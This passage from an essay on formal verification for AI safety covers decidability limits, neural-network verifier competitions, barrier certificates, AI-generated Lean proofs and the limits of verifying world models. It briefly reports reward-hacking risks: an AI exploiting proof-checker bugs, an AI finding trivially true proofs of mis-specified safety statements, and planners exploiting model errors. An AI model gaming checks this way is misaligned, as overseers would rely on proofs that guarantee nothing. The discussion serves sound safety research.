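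When a controller receives observations, its plan has to specify an action for every possible history of readings. With two actions and two possible readings at each step, ten steps give 1,023 histories at which it must act, and about 10³⁰⁸ possible plans. An algorithm can avoid listing the plans by following one sequence of actions and readings at a time, picking the best action at each point and averaging over the readings, which takes little memory. For ten steps there are about a million such sequences, but for the 40 steps of a 4-second stop there are about 10²⁴.

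Many planning methods avoid a fixed horizon by giving later events less weight. If each step of 0.1 seconds counts 1% less than the one before, everything after 46 seconds has a combined weight below 1% of the total, so an algorithm can ignore it and still get an approximate answer. This suits safety poorly, because a fatal collision one minute away would count only 0.24% as much as one now.

### Probabilities that nobody knows

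The calculations so far need exact probabilities, which developers rarely have. If brakes fail at each stop with a probability somewhere between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000, the risk of at least one failure over 1,000 stops is between 9.5% and 63%, and a cautious verifier has to report 63%.

The sets of probability distributions in Dalrymple and colleagues' world models allow for this. For a fixed controller or a fixed horizon, finding the worst case takes little extra computation if each set is defined by a range for each probability. At each state, the verifier ranks the possible next states by risk and gives the riskiest ones as much probability as the ranges allow.

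This method treats each unknown probability separately, which can exaggerate the risk. Suppose the vehicle must cross two lanes, and a collision occurs if the driver in the first lane gives way and the driver in the second does not. Each driver gives way with the same unknown probability q, between 0.4 and 0.6. The risk is q(1 − q), which is at most 25%. A verifier that picks the worst q for each lane separately, 0.6 for the first and 0.4 for the second, gets 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%.

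Taking the shared value into account can require much more computation. A shared unknown can act as a true-or-false variable in a logical formula, with 1 for true and 0 for false. A model can then test a randomly chosen part of the formula. Some choice of the unknowns makes the test certain to succeed only if some assignment makes the whole formula true, so the problem is NP-hard. It is still decidable, because the risk is a ratio of polynomials in the unknown probabilities and Tarski's procedure applies.

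The threshold problem remains undecidable when facts are also hidden, because known probabilities are a special case of unknown ones. Ammann wants a modelling language that covers both Bayesian uncertainty, where probabilities express degrees of belief, and Knightian uncertainty, where the probabilities are unknown. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists teams working on such a language and on verifying models that involve chance. A common language would make these models easier to write and combine but would not make the undecidable questions decidable.

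Simulation can replace an exact calculation when the model is too large for one. About 18,500 independent runs are enough to estimate a fixed controller's risk to within one percentage point with 95% confidence, whether the model has ten states or 10²⁷. This works even if some facts are hidden from the controller, because the estimate uses only the outcomes of the runs. But someone must choose the model's probabilities beforehand, and random runs do not search for the worst choices that people or attackers could make. The result is a statistical guarantee for one controller in one fully specified model.

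### Why a neural network is hard to check

A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies an *activation function* to the result. The most common one in verification research is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves the others unchanged. A typical verification problem is to determine whether any combination of inputs within given ranges produces a forbidden output.

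Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that deciding whether some input makes a ReLU network produce a forbidden output is NP-complete. The problem is in NP because such an input is short evidence that the output can occur. To show hardness, one can turn a logical formula into a network with a neuron for each condition in the formula. For the condition "a or b or not c", where 1 stands for true and 0 for false, the neuron computes ReLU(c − a − b), which is 1 if the condition is false and 0 if it is true. The formula is true if all these neurons output 0.

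The inputs could also take values between 0 and 1, which the network must reject. The expression ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) equals x up to 1/2 and 1 − x after that, so it is zero only when x is 0 or 1. With v variables and c conditions, the network needs c + 2v neurons in a single hidden layer. For 100 variables and 500 conditions, that is only 700 neurons, but there are about 10³⁰ combinations of 0s and 1s. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 test problems built this way. Their answers are known in advance, which makes them useful for finding bugs in verifiers.

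Most networks do not encode hard formulas, and the leading tools exploit this with a method called *branch and bound*. They first compute quick bounds on the output. For ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) with x between −1 and 1, each term is between 0 and 1, so the output is at most 2. If that bound is too loose, the tool splits the problem by the sign of x. In each case, one term is always 0, so the bound falls to 1, the true maximum. In the worst case, the tool has to split on every neuron, and the number of cases doubles with each split.

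### Smooth functions, transformers and rounding

Some networks use smooth activation functions that contain exponentials, such as the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Omri Isac, Yoni Zohar, Clark Barrett and Guy Katz showed in 2023 that for a certain set of these functions, exact verification is decidable if and only if formulas about real numbers with exponentials are decidable. Whether those formulas are decidable is the same open question that arose for hybrid systems. A delta-decision avoids this question because the inputs have bounded ranges.

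Transformers, the networks behind current language models, also use exponentials when they weigh different parts of their input, so verifying them on inputs of a fixed length raises the same question. Marco Sälzer, Eric Alsmann and Martin Lange showed in 2024 that when inputs can be any length and arithmetic is exact, no algorithm can decide for every transformer of a certain broad class whether some input makes it answer yes. The problem becomes decidable if the arithmetic uses a fixed number of digits, though some versions provably cannot be solved in polynomial time.

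Similarly, a network that feeds its outputs back into itself can simulate any Turing machine with a fixed number of neurons and exact arithmetic, as Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag showed in the 1990s using the base-4 stack encoding. With only 32 bits per neuron, a network of 1,000 neurons has at most 2^32,000 states, so its safety is decidable in principle. Limiting precision does not remove the NP-hardness of verifying ReLU networks, because the encoding of formulas uses only small whole numbers.

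Many tools prove a property for exact arithmetic, but the computer that runs the network rounds at every step, so a property proved with a very small margin may not hold for the running program. Until 2026, the competition accepted counterexamples that violated a specification only within a small tolerance, so two tools could give opposite answers and both count as correct. The organisers now require the input to meet the specification exactly, but Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that verdicts on borderline cases can still depend on how the software rounds. PyRAT, one of the tools, accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor.

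### What current tools can verify

In the 2026 competition, the best tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track (94%), proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. The main track had 24 sets of problems. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), reports 16 for the year before. One set comes from ACAS Xu, a system of 45 small networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. Some of its problems originally took days, but the competition allows about two minutes for each.

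We can infer little about large networks from the 94%. Nearly a third of the problems involve networks with about 4,000 *parameters*, the numbers that training adjusts. The competition's networks range from about 100 parameters to 138 million, the size of an image classifier called VGG-16. Some of the VGG-16 problems allow only one pixel to change. The vision transformers have at most 76,000 parameters and classify only about 60% of their test images correctly. Their problems allow each pixel to change by at most 1/255 of its range.

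Even for networks trained to be easy to verify, the guarantee covers only some inputs. In one example from Ladner and colleagues, a network classifies 84% of small test images correctly, but the verifier α,β-CROWN could prove for only 66% that the answer stays correct under any slight change to the pixels. A wider version of the network was more accurate, but α,β-CROWN could prove this for only 60% of the images, and 14% of the checks hit the 1,000-second time limit.

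Verifiers can also be wrong. Ladner and colleagues counted 94 answers from NeuralSAT, the fourth-placed tool, that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, and one such answer from α,β-CROWN. Some tools handle larger networks with statistical methods, which give only probabilistic guarantees. The organisers hope eventually to require a proof that a separate program can check.

### A network in control of a vehicle

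If a network controls a physical system, its output affects its next input, and a verifier that bounds each step separately can lose important information. Suppose the speed is between 19 and 21 m/s and the controller reduces it by a tenth at every step. After one step, the speed is between 17.1 and 18.9 m/s. A verifier that ignores how the reduction depends on the speed subtracts the largest reduction from the lowest speed and the smallest reduction from the highest speed, and gets a range from 16.9 to 19.1 m/s. After 40 steps, the true range is 0.03 m/s wide, but the computed one is about 90 m/s wide.

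Better tools keep track of how the quantities depend on each other. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) compares four of them on 12 control problems. In one problem, a network with five layers of 20 neurons must keep a car a safe distance behind another that suddenly slows down. Each of the four tools took less than four seconds to prove that the network succeeds for five seconds of driving.

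The other networks are small too, with at most 1,000 neurons, and the guarantees cover only seconds. One tool took almost an hour to verify five seconds of a quadcopter's flight, though another took 33 seconds. No tool could verify a 40-second spacecraft docking manoeuvre, whose speed limit depends on the distance to the other craft. The results also depend on details of the model. One pendulum controller meets its specification if it updates its output every 0.05 seconds, but fails if it responds continuously.

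*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, September 2026) presented CLIPPER, a tool that applies branch and bound to the network and the physics together. On discrete-time versions of these problems, CLIPPER proved six of the eight specifications that hold. It solved every problem that any of the five comparison tools solved.

CLIPPER was also tested on a problem similar to the braking vehicle. A network receives camera images and the vehicle's speed, and must stop the vehicle before it reaches an obstacle up to 60 m away. Earlier work had divided the possible distances and speeds into 10,000 cells. Simulations found crashes in 3,463 cells and a verifier proved 2,669 safe, leaving 3,868 undecided. CLIPPER settled another 1,116, so 2,752 remain undecided. With a known braking rate and a simple rule for when to brake, the stopping-distance formula v²/(2b) settles every cell at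 once.

The guarantee for the proved cells also depends on a model of the camera. A second network generates an image from the distance and four bounded random numbers, and the proof covers only images that this network can produce. A reflection or a dirty lens may cause a real camera to record an image outside this range.

### The distance to language models

Language models are far larger than any of these networks. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Large Language Models* (2023) cites GPT-NeoX-20B, an open model from 2022 with 20 billion parameters, about 145 times as many as VGG-16 and 260,000 times as many as the largest vision transformer in the competition. Companies rarely publish the sizes of their frontier models, but the open-weight model Kimi K2 had about a trillion parameters in 2025.

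Faster tools alone would not close the gap, because the specifications also differ. "The label stays the same if no pixel changes by more than 1/255" is a precise statement about a small set of inputs, but nobody has a comparable statement for "never gives dangerous advice".

Developers can still use a large network behind a small verified safeguard, such as the vehicle's separate brake circuit. Ammann's programme also aims to use learned certificates when developers cannot prove a property of the network directly.

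For text, the safeguard could be a small network that screens messages before they reach the language model. The competition includes two such filters with about 4,000 parameters each, one for questions about whether the user is talking to a machine and one for medical questions. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers. The verifier then draws a box around the numbers for a sentence and some of its paraphrases, and tries to prove that the filter gives every point in the box the same label. If it succeeds, the guarantee covers every paraphrase inside the box, but a user can still phrase the question in a way that falls outside it.

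## Can proofs succeed where decision procedures cannot?

A developer who wants to certify one product needs only one proof, and checking a proof is usually far easier than finding it. Mathlib, a library of mathematics in the proof language Lean, shows how large the difference can be. More than 700 contributors have written its 2.5 million lines since 2017 (Hales, 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*), and a program can check the whole library in about 100 seconds (De Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*).

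How often a search for proofs succeeds on the systems people actually build depends on what kind of proof they look for.

### A boundary that no run crosses

For systems with continuous motion, a common certificate is the *barrier function*, which Prajna and Jadbabaie, in *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates*, introduced as a way to separate all runs from the unsafe states. It assigns a number B to every state. In one version of the definition,

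- B is at most 0 in every starting state,
- B is greater than 0 in every unsafe state, and
- B never rises along a run.

A run that starts with B at or below 0 can therefore never become unsafe. Checking the last condition does not require solving the differential equation, because the equation directly gives the rate of change of B.

For a vehicle that brakes at rate b towards a wall at position d, take

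B = v² − 2b(d − p).

With b = 5 and d = 42, this is the polynomial g from the discussion of invariant regions with its sign reversed. It stays constant during braking for any b, because v² falls at the rate 2bv and the other term rises at the same rate. With v = 20, it starts at 400 − 420 = −20. At the wall or beyond it, B would be at least v², which is never negative. So the vehicle never reaches the wall. (To satisfy the definition exactly, add 10 to B, which then starts at −10 and is at least 10 in every unsafe state.)

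A hybrid system can have a different function in each mode, as long as the value does not rise at a switch either. Suppose braking starts within the first 0.09 seconds. Let s be the time since the start, and use B + 200(0.09 − s) in drive mode. Driving at 20 m/s raises B by 200 per second, and the added term falls by 200 per second, so the total stays at −20 + 18 = −2. The added term is never negative, so dropping it when braking starts cannot raise the value. The value therefore stays at −2 or lower, which keeps the vehicle at least 0.2 m from the wall.

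One function can also cover brakes whose strength varies. If they always deliver at least 4.8 m/s², the formula can use b = 4.8. B then starts at −3.2 and changes at the rate 2v(4.8 − a), where a is the actual braking rate, so it never rises. Fulton and Platzer impose a braking condition on their car that holds exactly where such a B is negative.

A run must cross the boundary B = 0 before it can become unsafe. If we check the rate of change of B only at that boundary, we must require B to be strictly falling there. Consider a point that moves along a line with x′ = 1, from x = −1 towards unsafe states that begin at x = 1. The function B = x³ is negative at the start and positive in the unsafe states. Its rate of change, 3x², is zero at the boundary x = 0, but the point still crosses it. The definition by Prajna and Jadbabaie that appears in Ratschan (2017), *Converse Theorems for Safety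 and Barrier Certificates*, therefore has a strict inequality at the boundary.

### Certificates for chance

If the system is random, a similar function B can bound the probability of harm. B must never be negative, must be at least 1 in every unsafe state, and must not rise on average in the next step, whatever the current state. The probability of ever entering an unsafe state is then at most the starting value of B.

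To see why, we can end each run when it becomes unsafe. The average of B over all runs never exceeds its starting value. If a share r of the runs has become unsafe by some time, those runs contribute at least r to the average, and the others contribute at least 0. So r never exceeds the starting value. Mathematicians call a quantity that does not rise on average a *supermartingale*.

For the worn brakes in the discussion of chance, we can set B to 1 after a failure, 0 after a replacement and 0.05 while the brakes are in use. With a 1% chance of failure and a 79% chance of staying in use, the average value of B after the next stop is 0.01 + 0.79 × 0.05 = 0.0495, which is below 0.05. The risk of failure is therefore at most 5% over any number of stops. The exact risk, 1/21 or about 4.8%, is the smallest in-use value of B for which this average does not exceed the current value. *Stochastic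 Safety for Markov Chains* develops the same link between supermartingales and certificates for systems whose risk must stay below a threshold.

If other people or an attacker can also affect the system, B must not rise on average, whatever they do. *Characterization of Safety in Stochastic Difference Inclusions using Barrier Functions* (Ghanbarpour and Sankaranarayanan, 2025) uses barrier functions to bound the worst-case probability of harm in such systems.

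A poor choice of B can make a safe system look dangerous. Suppose a cruise controller halves the speed error e every second, and then a random gust adds or subtracts 0.1 m/s. Errors of 1 m/s or more are unsafe. If B = e², its average after one step is e²/4 + 0.01, so B can rise by up to 0.01 per step. The argument above then bounds the risk over T steps only by the starting value plus 0.01T. If the error starts at zero, this bound is 10% after 10 seconds and 100% after 100 seconds. The true risk is zero, because the error never exceeds 0.2 m/s. To prove this, we can choose a B that is 0 for errors up to 0.2 m/s and increases in a straight line to 1 at an error of 1 m/s. This B starts at 0 and never rises, so the bound is zero.

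For polynomial systems, a computer can look for a good bound. *Stochastic Safety Verification Using Barrier Certificates* (2004) shows how to compute a bound and its certificate together by convex optimisation, for which efficient methods exist.

### Which safe systems have a certificate?

Under the definition with the strict inequality, some safe systems have no barrier function, such as a vehicle parked at 40 m. B would have to reach 0 somewhere between the vehicle and the wall and be falling there, but nothing moves in this model, so B cannot fall. The version that only requires B not to rise allows a barrier function here, such as B = p − 41.

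Ratschan proves that every robustly safe differential equation has a barrier function, even under the strict definition, if the set of safe states is bounded and the starting states do not touch the unsafe ones. The proof starts with the set of all states the system can reach under small disturbances. An undisturbed run can cross the edge of this set only once, and only inwards. The proof then defines B as the time until the crossing for a state outside the set, and as minus the time since the crossing for a state inside it. Near the edge, B falls by exactly 1 every second. A final step smooths B and extends it to all other states.

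*A Converse Robust-Safety Theorem for Differential Inclusions* (Maghenem and Ghanbarpour, 2022) extends the result to models that allow several velocities in the same state, and to unbounded safe regions. It also proves the reverse, so in this setting a system is robustly safe if and only if it has a suitable certificate.

These theorems are of limited help in finding a certificate. The construction needs the set of reachable states, and a developer who already knew that set would not need a barrier function. The resulting function may also have no simple formula.

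Amir Ali Ahmadi, Miroslav Krstic and Pablo Parrilo found a clear example of this problem in 2011. It concerns Lyapunov functions, which certify that a system returns to rest:

x′ = −x + xy

y′ = −y

Every run of this system approaches x = y = 0, but no polynomial is a Lyapunov function for it, because x can grow enormously before it shrinks. From x = 10, y = 20, the system reaches x ≈ 66 million, y = 2 after 2.3 seconds. A Lyapunov function has to be lower there than at the start. As the starting point moves further out, the later value of x grows exponentially, so a polynomial would eventually be higher at the later point. The function ln(1 + x²) + y² works because logarithms grow slowly. In this example, it falls from about 405 to 40. A developer who searched only among polynomials would never find a certificate, although a short one exists.

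### How computers search for certificates

Most methods fix the form of B and solve for its coefficients. For the vehicle, one might try B = v² + cp + k. During braking, B changes at the rate (c − 10)v, so it never rises if c ≤ 10. It starts at 400 + k, so k must be at most −400. It is positive in every unsafe state if c ≥ 0 and 42c + k > 0. The values c = 10 and k = −410 meet these conditions and give the certificate above with 10 added.

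In larger problems, the conditions require polynomials to be nonnegative over whole regions. Tarski's procedure can find suitable coefficients whenever they exist, but it is too slow for problems with many variables. The usual alternative is to look for a *sum of squares*. For example, 2x² − 2xy + y² is never negative because it equals x² + (x − y)². Standard optimisation software can search for the squares and the coefficients of B together.

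This method can miss certificates because some polynomials, such as x⁴y² + x²y⁴ − 3x²y² + 1, are never negative but are not sums of squares. On a bounded region, Mihai Putinar's theorem guarantees that every strictly positive polynomial can be expressed using squares and the polynomials that define the region, although the squares may need a very high degree. The guarantee fails on unbounded regions. *On Completeness of SDP-Based Barrier Certificate Synthesis over Unbounded Domains* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2023) gives the example x′ = x, with starting states x³ ≥ 0 and unsafe states x ≤ −1. The function B = −x is a certificate, but the required expression does not exist, so the standard search cannot find it. The paper makes the method complete by converting the unbounded problem into a bounded one.

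The number of unknowns also grows quickly with the number of variables. A general polynomial of degree 4 has 15 coefficients in two variables, 1,001 in ten, and about 4.6 million in a hundred. Because of rounding, optimisation software may also return a function that slightly violates a condition, so the developer still has to check the result with exact arithmetic.

Software for these searches includes PRoTECT, which handles polynomial systems with or without randomness, and FOSSIL, which handles only systems without randomness. *PRoTECT* (2024) describes both tools. FOSSIL proposes a certificate, looks for a state where the certificate fails, and uses that state to improve the next proposal.

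A similar loop can train a neural network to serve as B. Ammann considers such *neural certificates* promising for systems like power grids with neural controllers, because AI can do the computationally demanding search and a small, trusted program can check the result. But checking a neural certificate can also take a lot of computation. The verifier has to show that the network's output does not rise in any of infinitely many states, and even simpler questions about ReLU networks are NP-complete. In 2024, Lujie Yang and colleagues trained neural controllers together with stability certificates and verified them for a drone that moves in a vertical plane. This was one of the larger examples at the time, but the model has only six state variables. Dividing the range of each variable into 100 intervals would already give 10¹² cells, and a power grid can have hundreds of variables. Branch and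 bound avoids examining most cells, but its worst-case running time is still exponential.

### Proofs that do not exist, and proofs of unknown length

Better search methods cannot remove every limit because, as Abou El Wafa and Platzer note, any sound and computable set of proof rules for differential dynamic logic leaves some true statements without a proof.

Even when a proof exists, no algorithm can always compute in advance how long it may be. If an algorithm could take any system's description and return a length limit, so that every provably safe system had a safety proof within its limit, one could build a vehicle that works like Pérez-Acle's program q. Its computer would calculate the limit for the vehicle itself, check every text up to that length, and drive the vehicle into the wall if it found a valid proof that the vehicle is safe. Otherwise, it would park the vehicle permanently.

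As with q, the computer finds no proof if the rules of proof are sound. But this search has finitely many texts to check, so it ends and the vehicle parks. A step-by-step record of this run proves that the vehicle is safe, and this proof must be longer than the limit. But the limit was supposed to be long enough for a proof of every provably safe system, so no such algorithm exists.

A developer who has searched for a proof for a year without success therefore can't generally conclude that none exists. For ordinary products, though, the time and money needed to find a proof have mattered much more than this limit, and AI has greatly changed both.

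### What AI has changed

People used to write formal proofs largely by hand. Hales, who led the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture about the densest way to stack spheres, estimates that its 500,000 lines took about 20 work-years. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Its AI had written 13 million lines for the proof in 11 days.

That project formalised a theorem mathematicians had already proved. The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, was still open when Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's AI model Claude found a proof, which Alpöge released on 20 November 2026 as 17 million lines of Lean. By the next day, dozens of people had compiled it and several independent programs had checked it. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the statement and the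 proof were correct.

On 25 November, within days of the original proof, Luke Sernau, colleagues at Anthropic and Claude posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that six proof checkers accepted the shorter proof after a five-hour run. The length of the first proof an AI finds may therefore be a poor guide to how long a proof has to be.

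People can check such a proof long before they understand it. The 22 November version of Rubinstein's guide to the argument is 265 pages long and still relies on thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove. A regulator could likewise accept a safety proof that nobody can follow in detail, provided the checker is reliable and the regulator understands the statement being proved.

AI has also made reliable checkers harder to build, because it is good at finding their bugs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the proof exploited a bug in Lean's official checker. It also passed an outdated version of a second checker, which had a different bug, so agreement between two checkers is not conclusive. Lean's developers released a fix one hour after receiving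 a short demonstration of the problem. Training an AI to produce accepted proofs also risks training it to exploit such bugs.

Lean now includes a checker with a formal proof that it cannot accept a contradiction, assuming that set theory is consistent. Claude wrote the checker and its proof under the supervision of Joachim Breitner, one of Lean's developers. A second version in another programming language protects against faults in the software that compiles and runs the first. Both versions accepted the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

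### Trust in the statement

If the checkers are reliable, the main remaining danger is a correct proof of the wrong statement. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a two-line example, which defines Fermat's Last Theorem as the claim that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c and any n ≥ 3. Lean compiles the definition without an error, but the claim is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample.

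This mistake would probably be discovered, because it makes the statement false and a false statement has no proof. A mistake can instead make a safety statement true. For example, a developer may intend the braking equations to apply as long as v ≥ 0, but type v > 20. The vehicle starts at exactly 20 m/s, so in differential dynamic logic the model has no runs. The statement "every run avoids the wall" is then true wherever the wall is, and its proof is trivial. An AI that looks for the easiest proof is likely to find one like this.

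One precaution is to also prove that the model allows normal behaviour, for example that the vehicle can get past 39 m. Abou El Wafa and Platzer's proof search for reachability claims can help with this.

The statement of the Riemann hypothesis was unusually easy to trust because it was already in Mathlib, where experts in Lean and number theory had examined it. Two programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was identical to it. Xena contrasts this kind of case with a recent AI-generated proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The meaning of that theorem depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena had not met anyone who had carefully checked the most intricate of them. A world model with vehicles, people and computers would probably need far more definitions, most of which would have no agreed mathematical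 form to compare them with.

The accompanying text can also differ from the formal statement. OpenAI published Lean code for 290 of its mathematics papers in October 2026, but Xena found that in about 38 cases the code does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen point out in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (2026) that an AI may change the meaning of an argument when translating it into Lean, and argue that this happened with OpenAI's proof of blow-up for the Navier–Stokes equations. The Lean proof can be correct even if the written one is not, but a regulator who reads a safety argument in English needs evidence that the Lean theorem is the same claim.

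Ammann's programme therefore treats the specifications and assumptions as the parts that people most need to audit, and funds tools that expose edge cases and hidden assumptions. AI can help with this work, but it cannot prove what people meant to require.

### From a conjecture to a product

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows that AI can find proofs that had eluded people for more than 150 years, and that programs can check millions of lines within a day. We can't infer from this that a given AI system has a safety certificate, because the Riemann hypothesis turned out to be true and provable, while a safety claim about a product may be false. If a language model sometimes gives dangerous advice, even a perfect prover cannot prove that it never does, though the prover may find an example that helps the developer fix the problem.

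The Riemann hypothesis takes a few lines to state once the necessary functions are defined, and it belongs to a theory that mathematicians have developed over generations. By contrast, a precise claim about a neural network with a trillion parameters includes all trillion numbers. Training set those numbers to improve performance, and they may have no structure that makes a short proof possible. If they don't, a proof might have to go through an enormous number of separate cases.

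Unlike mathematicians, who cannot change a conjecture to make it easier to prove, developers can change a design to make its safety easier to prove. If braking may weaken to 4 m/s², no proof can show that a vehicle at 20 m/s always stops within 42 m, because it may need 50 m. But if the developer makes the vehicle start braking 51 m from the wall, B = v² − 8(51 − p) starts at −8 and proves that the vehicle stops in time. AI could search for designs and proofs together, discarding designs whose safety it cannot prove.

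## Can the world model itself be verified?

The proof for the redesigned vehicle, which starts braking 51 m from the wall, assumes that its brakes always deliver at least 4 m/s². On ice they might deliver only 1 m/s², so the vehicle would need 200 m to stop. The proof would still be correct, but the vehicle would hit the wall. The value of a safety proof therefore depends on the world model. Calling a world model "verified" can mean three different things.

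### Consistent, sound or true

A model is *internally consistent* if its parts fit together. For example, its probabilities add up to 1 and every permitted action leads to some next state. A program can often check this.

A model is a *sound abstraction* of a more detailed theory if it allows everything the theory allows. Both are mathematical objects, so a proof can establish this relation.

A model is *true of the world* if real vehicles behave only in ways it allows. No proof can establish this, because a real road is not a mathematical object. We can only check the model against the road by observation.

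A consistent world model can easily be wrong. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues (2026) asked five language models to turn descriptions of nine simple games into formal world models, three times each. Of the 135 results, 134 passed a strict consistency check, but only 28 exactly matched the researchers' own model of the game. The language models' main error was adding structure. Some mismatches may be harmless, because the comparison also penalises a world model for splitting one state into two. But the comparison covers only the first three moves, so it misses later errors.

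### Six levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank approaches to world models by how much safety they would provide if they worked:

| Level | World model | What a proof can establish about it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; the assumptions are implicit in the training data | Nothing |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | At most consistency |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, tested against models that people have proposed | Consistency of the generated models |
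| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | Consistency |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound abstractions of the laws of physics | Consistency and soundness |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | Nothing, but the guarantee needs no model |

The tests at Level 2 and the audit at Level 3 provide evidence that a model is true but do not prove it. Level 4 still relies on the laws of physics being right. Dalrymple and colleagues consider this a small risk, because current theories seem completely accurate in the conditions that matter for today's AI systems, and the specification can require the system to stay within those conditions. A larger problem is that the laws of physics do not determine whether a particular road is icy, so someone has to measure that or allow for the possibility of ice.

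At Level 5, the specification can cover only the system's inputs and outputs. A developer can prove that the controller sends a braking signal whenever its distance reading is below 42 m, whatever the world is like. But nobody can prove at this level that the vehicle stops, because the brakes fail in some possible worlds.

### What finite data can show

In *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences*, Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) argue that nobody can verify a model of a natural system. One reason is that natural systems are never closed, so something outside the model can always affect them. For the vehicle, this could be an oil spill.

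Another reason is that several models can fit the same data. Suppose a developer has tested the vehicle's brakes at speeds up to 15 m/s and always measured a deceleration of 5 m/s². The data fit a model in which the brakes deliver 5 m/s² at every speed, but they fit equally well a model in which the brakes deliver only 4 m/s² above 15 m/s. From 20 m/s, the stopping distance is 40 m in the first model and about 44.4 m in the second, so only the first predicts that the vehicle stops before a wall 42 m away. *Ground-water models cannot be validated* (1992) describes the same problem with models of aquifers and concludes that they can only be "tested and invalidated".

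Learning theory offers error bounds instead of proof. Suppose a developer considers only models that can be written in 100 bits, and keeps one that correctly predicts N independent observations. A model that is wrong with probability above ε predicts all N correctly with probability at most (1 − ε)ᴺ, which is less than e^(−εN). There are 2¹⁰⁰ candidates, so the probability that at least one such model does so is at most 2¹⁰⁰ · e^(−εN). To keep this below 5%, the developer needs about 72/ε observations, which is 7,200 for an error rate of 1% and 72 million for an error rate of one in a million.

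This bound assumes that the observations are independent and come from the same conditions in which the model will be used. The data cannot prove either assumption, and an AI system can make the second one false by changing its surroundings. A planner also searches for actions that score well in the model, so it tends to find actions whose value the model overestimates. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey, concludes that predictive accuracy alone does not show that a world model is safe to use.

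### Induction over all computable worlds

A developer could try to avoid choosing the candidates by considering every world that a computer can simulate. Ray Solomonoff proposed a way to do this in the 1960s. The *Solomonoff prior* of some data is the probability that a universal computer running a random string of bits as its program produces output that begins with those data. A program of k bits has probability 2⁻ᵏ, so short explanations count for more than long ones. The developer can then predict the next observation by comparing the priors of the possible continuations.

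*On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) notes that the predictions of Solomonoff induction converge to the right ones for data from any computable probability distribution. But no algorithm can compute them exactly, because some programs run forever without printing the data, and no general method can identify those programs.

The prior can be approximated only in a weak sense. As *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) explains, an algorithm can get closer to the prior at each step, as it finds more programs that print the data. But a prediction is a ratio of two prior probabilities, and its approximation can temporarily move away from the right value. The approximation converges in the limit, but no algorithm can compute how far off it still is, so a verifier could not use it to certify a fixed level of risk.

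Choosing actions is even harder. In *On the Computability of AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2015) study an ideal agent that uses Solomonoff's method to predict the results of its actions and picks the best action. They prove that no algorithm can converge to this agent's choices in general, although one can converge to choices within any fixed tolerance of the best.

Restricting the set of hypotheses makes the calculation possible but may exclude the true world. Suppose a controller considers only a dry road, where the brakes deliver 5 m/s², and a wet one, where they deliver 2.5 m/s². The road is actually icy, and the controller measures 1 m/s² with a typical error of 0.5 m/s². If the errors follow a bell curve, this measurement favours "wet" over "dry" by almost a trillion to one. The controller becomes nearly certain that it needs 80 m to stop, when it needs 200 m.

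Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that exact Bayesian induction is usually intractable, and suggest approximating it with neural networks or random sampling. More computing power brings these approximations closer to the exact answer for the chosen hypotheses, but it does not add hypotheses that were left out, such as one in which the road is icy.

### Confidence over many steps

Even a very accurate model becomes unreliable over a long enough horizon. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε = 10⁻⁶ at each step, the formula (1 − ε)ⁿ from Dalrymple and colleagues gives about 37% (e⁻¹) confidence in a proof covering n = 10⁶ steps. A controller that acts every 0.1 seconds takes a million steps in about 28 hours. For a 4-second stop, which takes 40 steps, the confidence is 99.996%.

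To reach 99% over a million steps, ε must be about 10⁻⁸. By the learning bound above, this would require about 7.2 billion independent observations, or 23 years of driving at ten observations per second.

The formula also requires ε to limit the chance of an error at each step *given that none has occurred so far*. Suppose a part is certain to fail exactly once in a million steps, with each step equally likely. The chance of failure at each step is one in a million, but the chance of completing them all without a failure is zero, not the 37% the formula would give.

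These figures are lower bounds on safety, since a wrong model does not always lead to harm. For example, if the brakes are stronger than the model assumes, the vehicle stops sooner.

### The 2024 criticism and the replies

In a 2024 essay on the limits of formal verification for AI safety, Andrew Dickson argued that proofs will apply at best to simplified and uncertain representations of the world, and that developers will rarely have enough detailed data about the world's current state to make precise predictions. Dickson gave the example of the Perseverance Mars lander, whose software engineers verified to be free of certain internal faults, although nobody proved that it would land safely. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds made the related objection that even with a proof relative to a world model, someone still has to show that the model matches reality.

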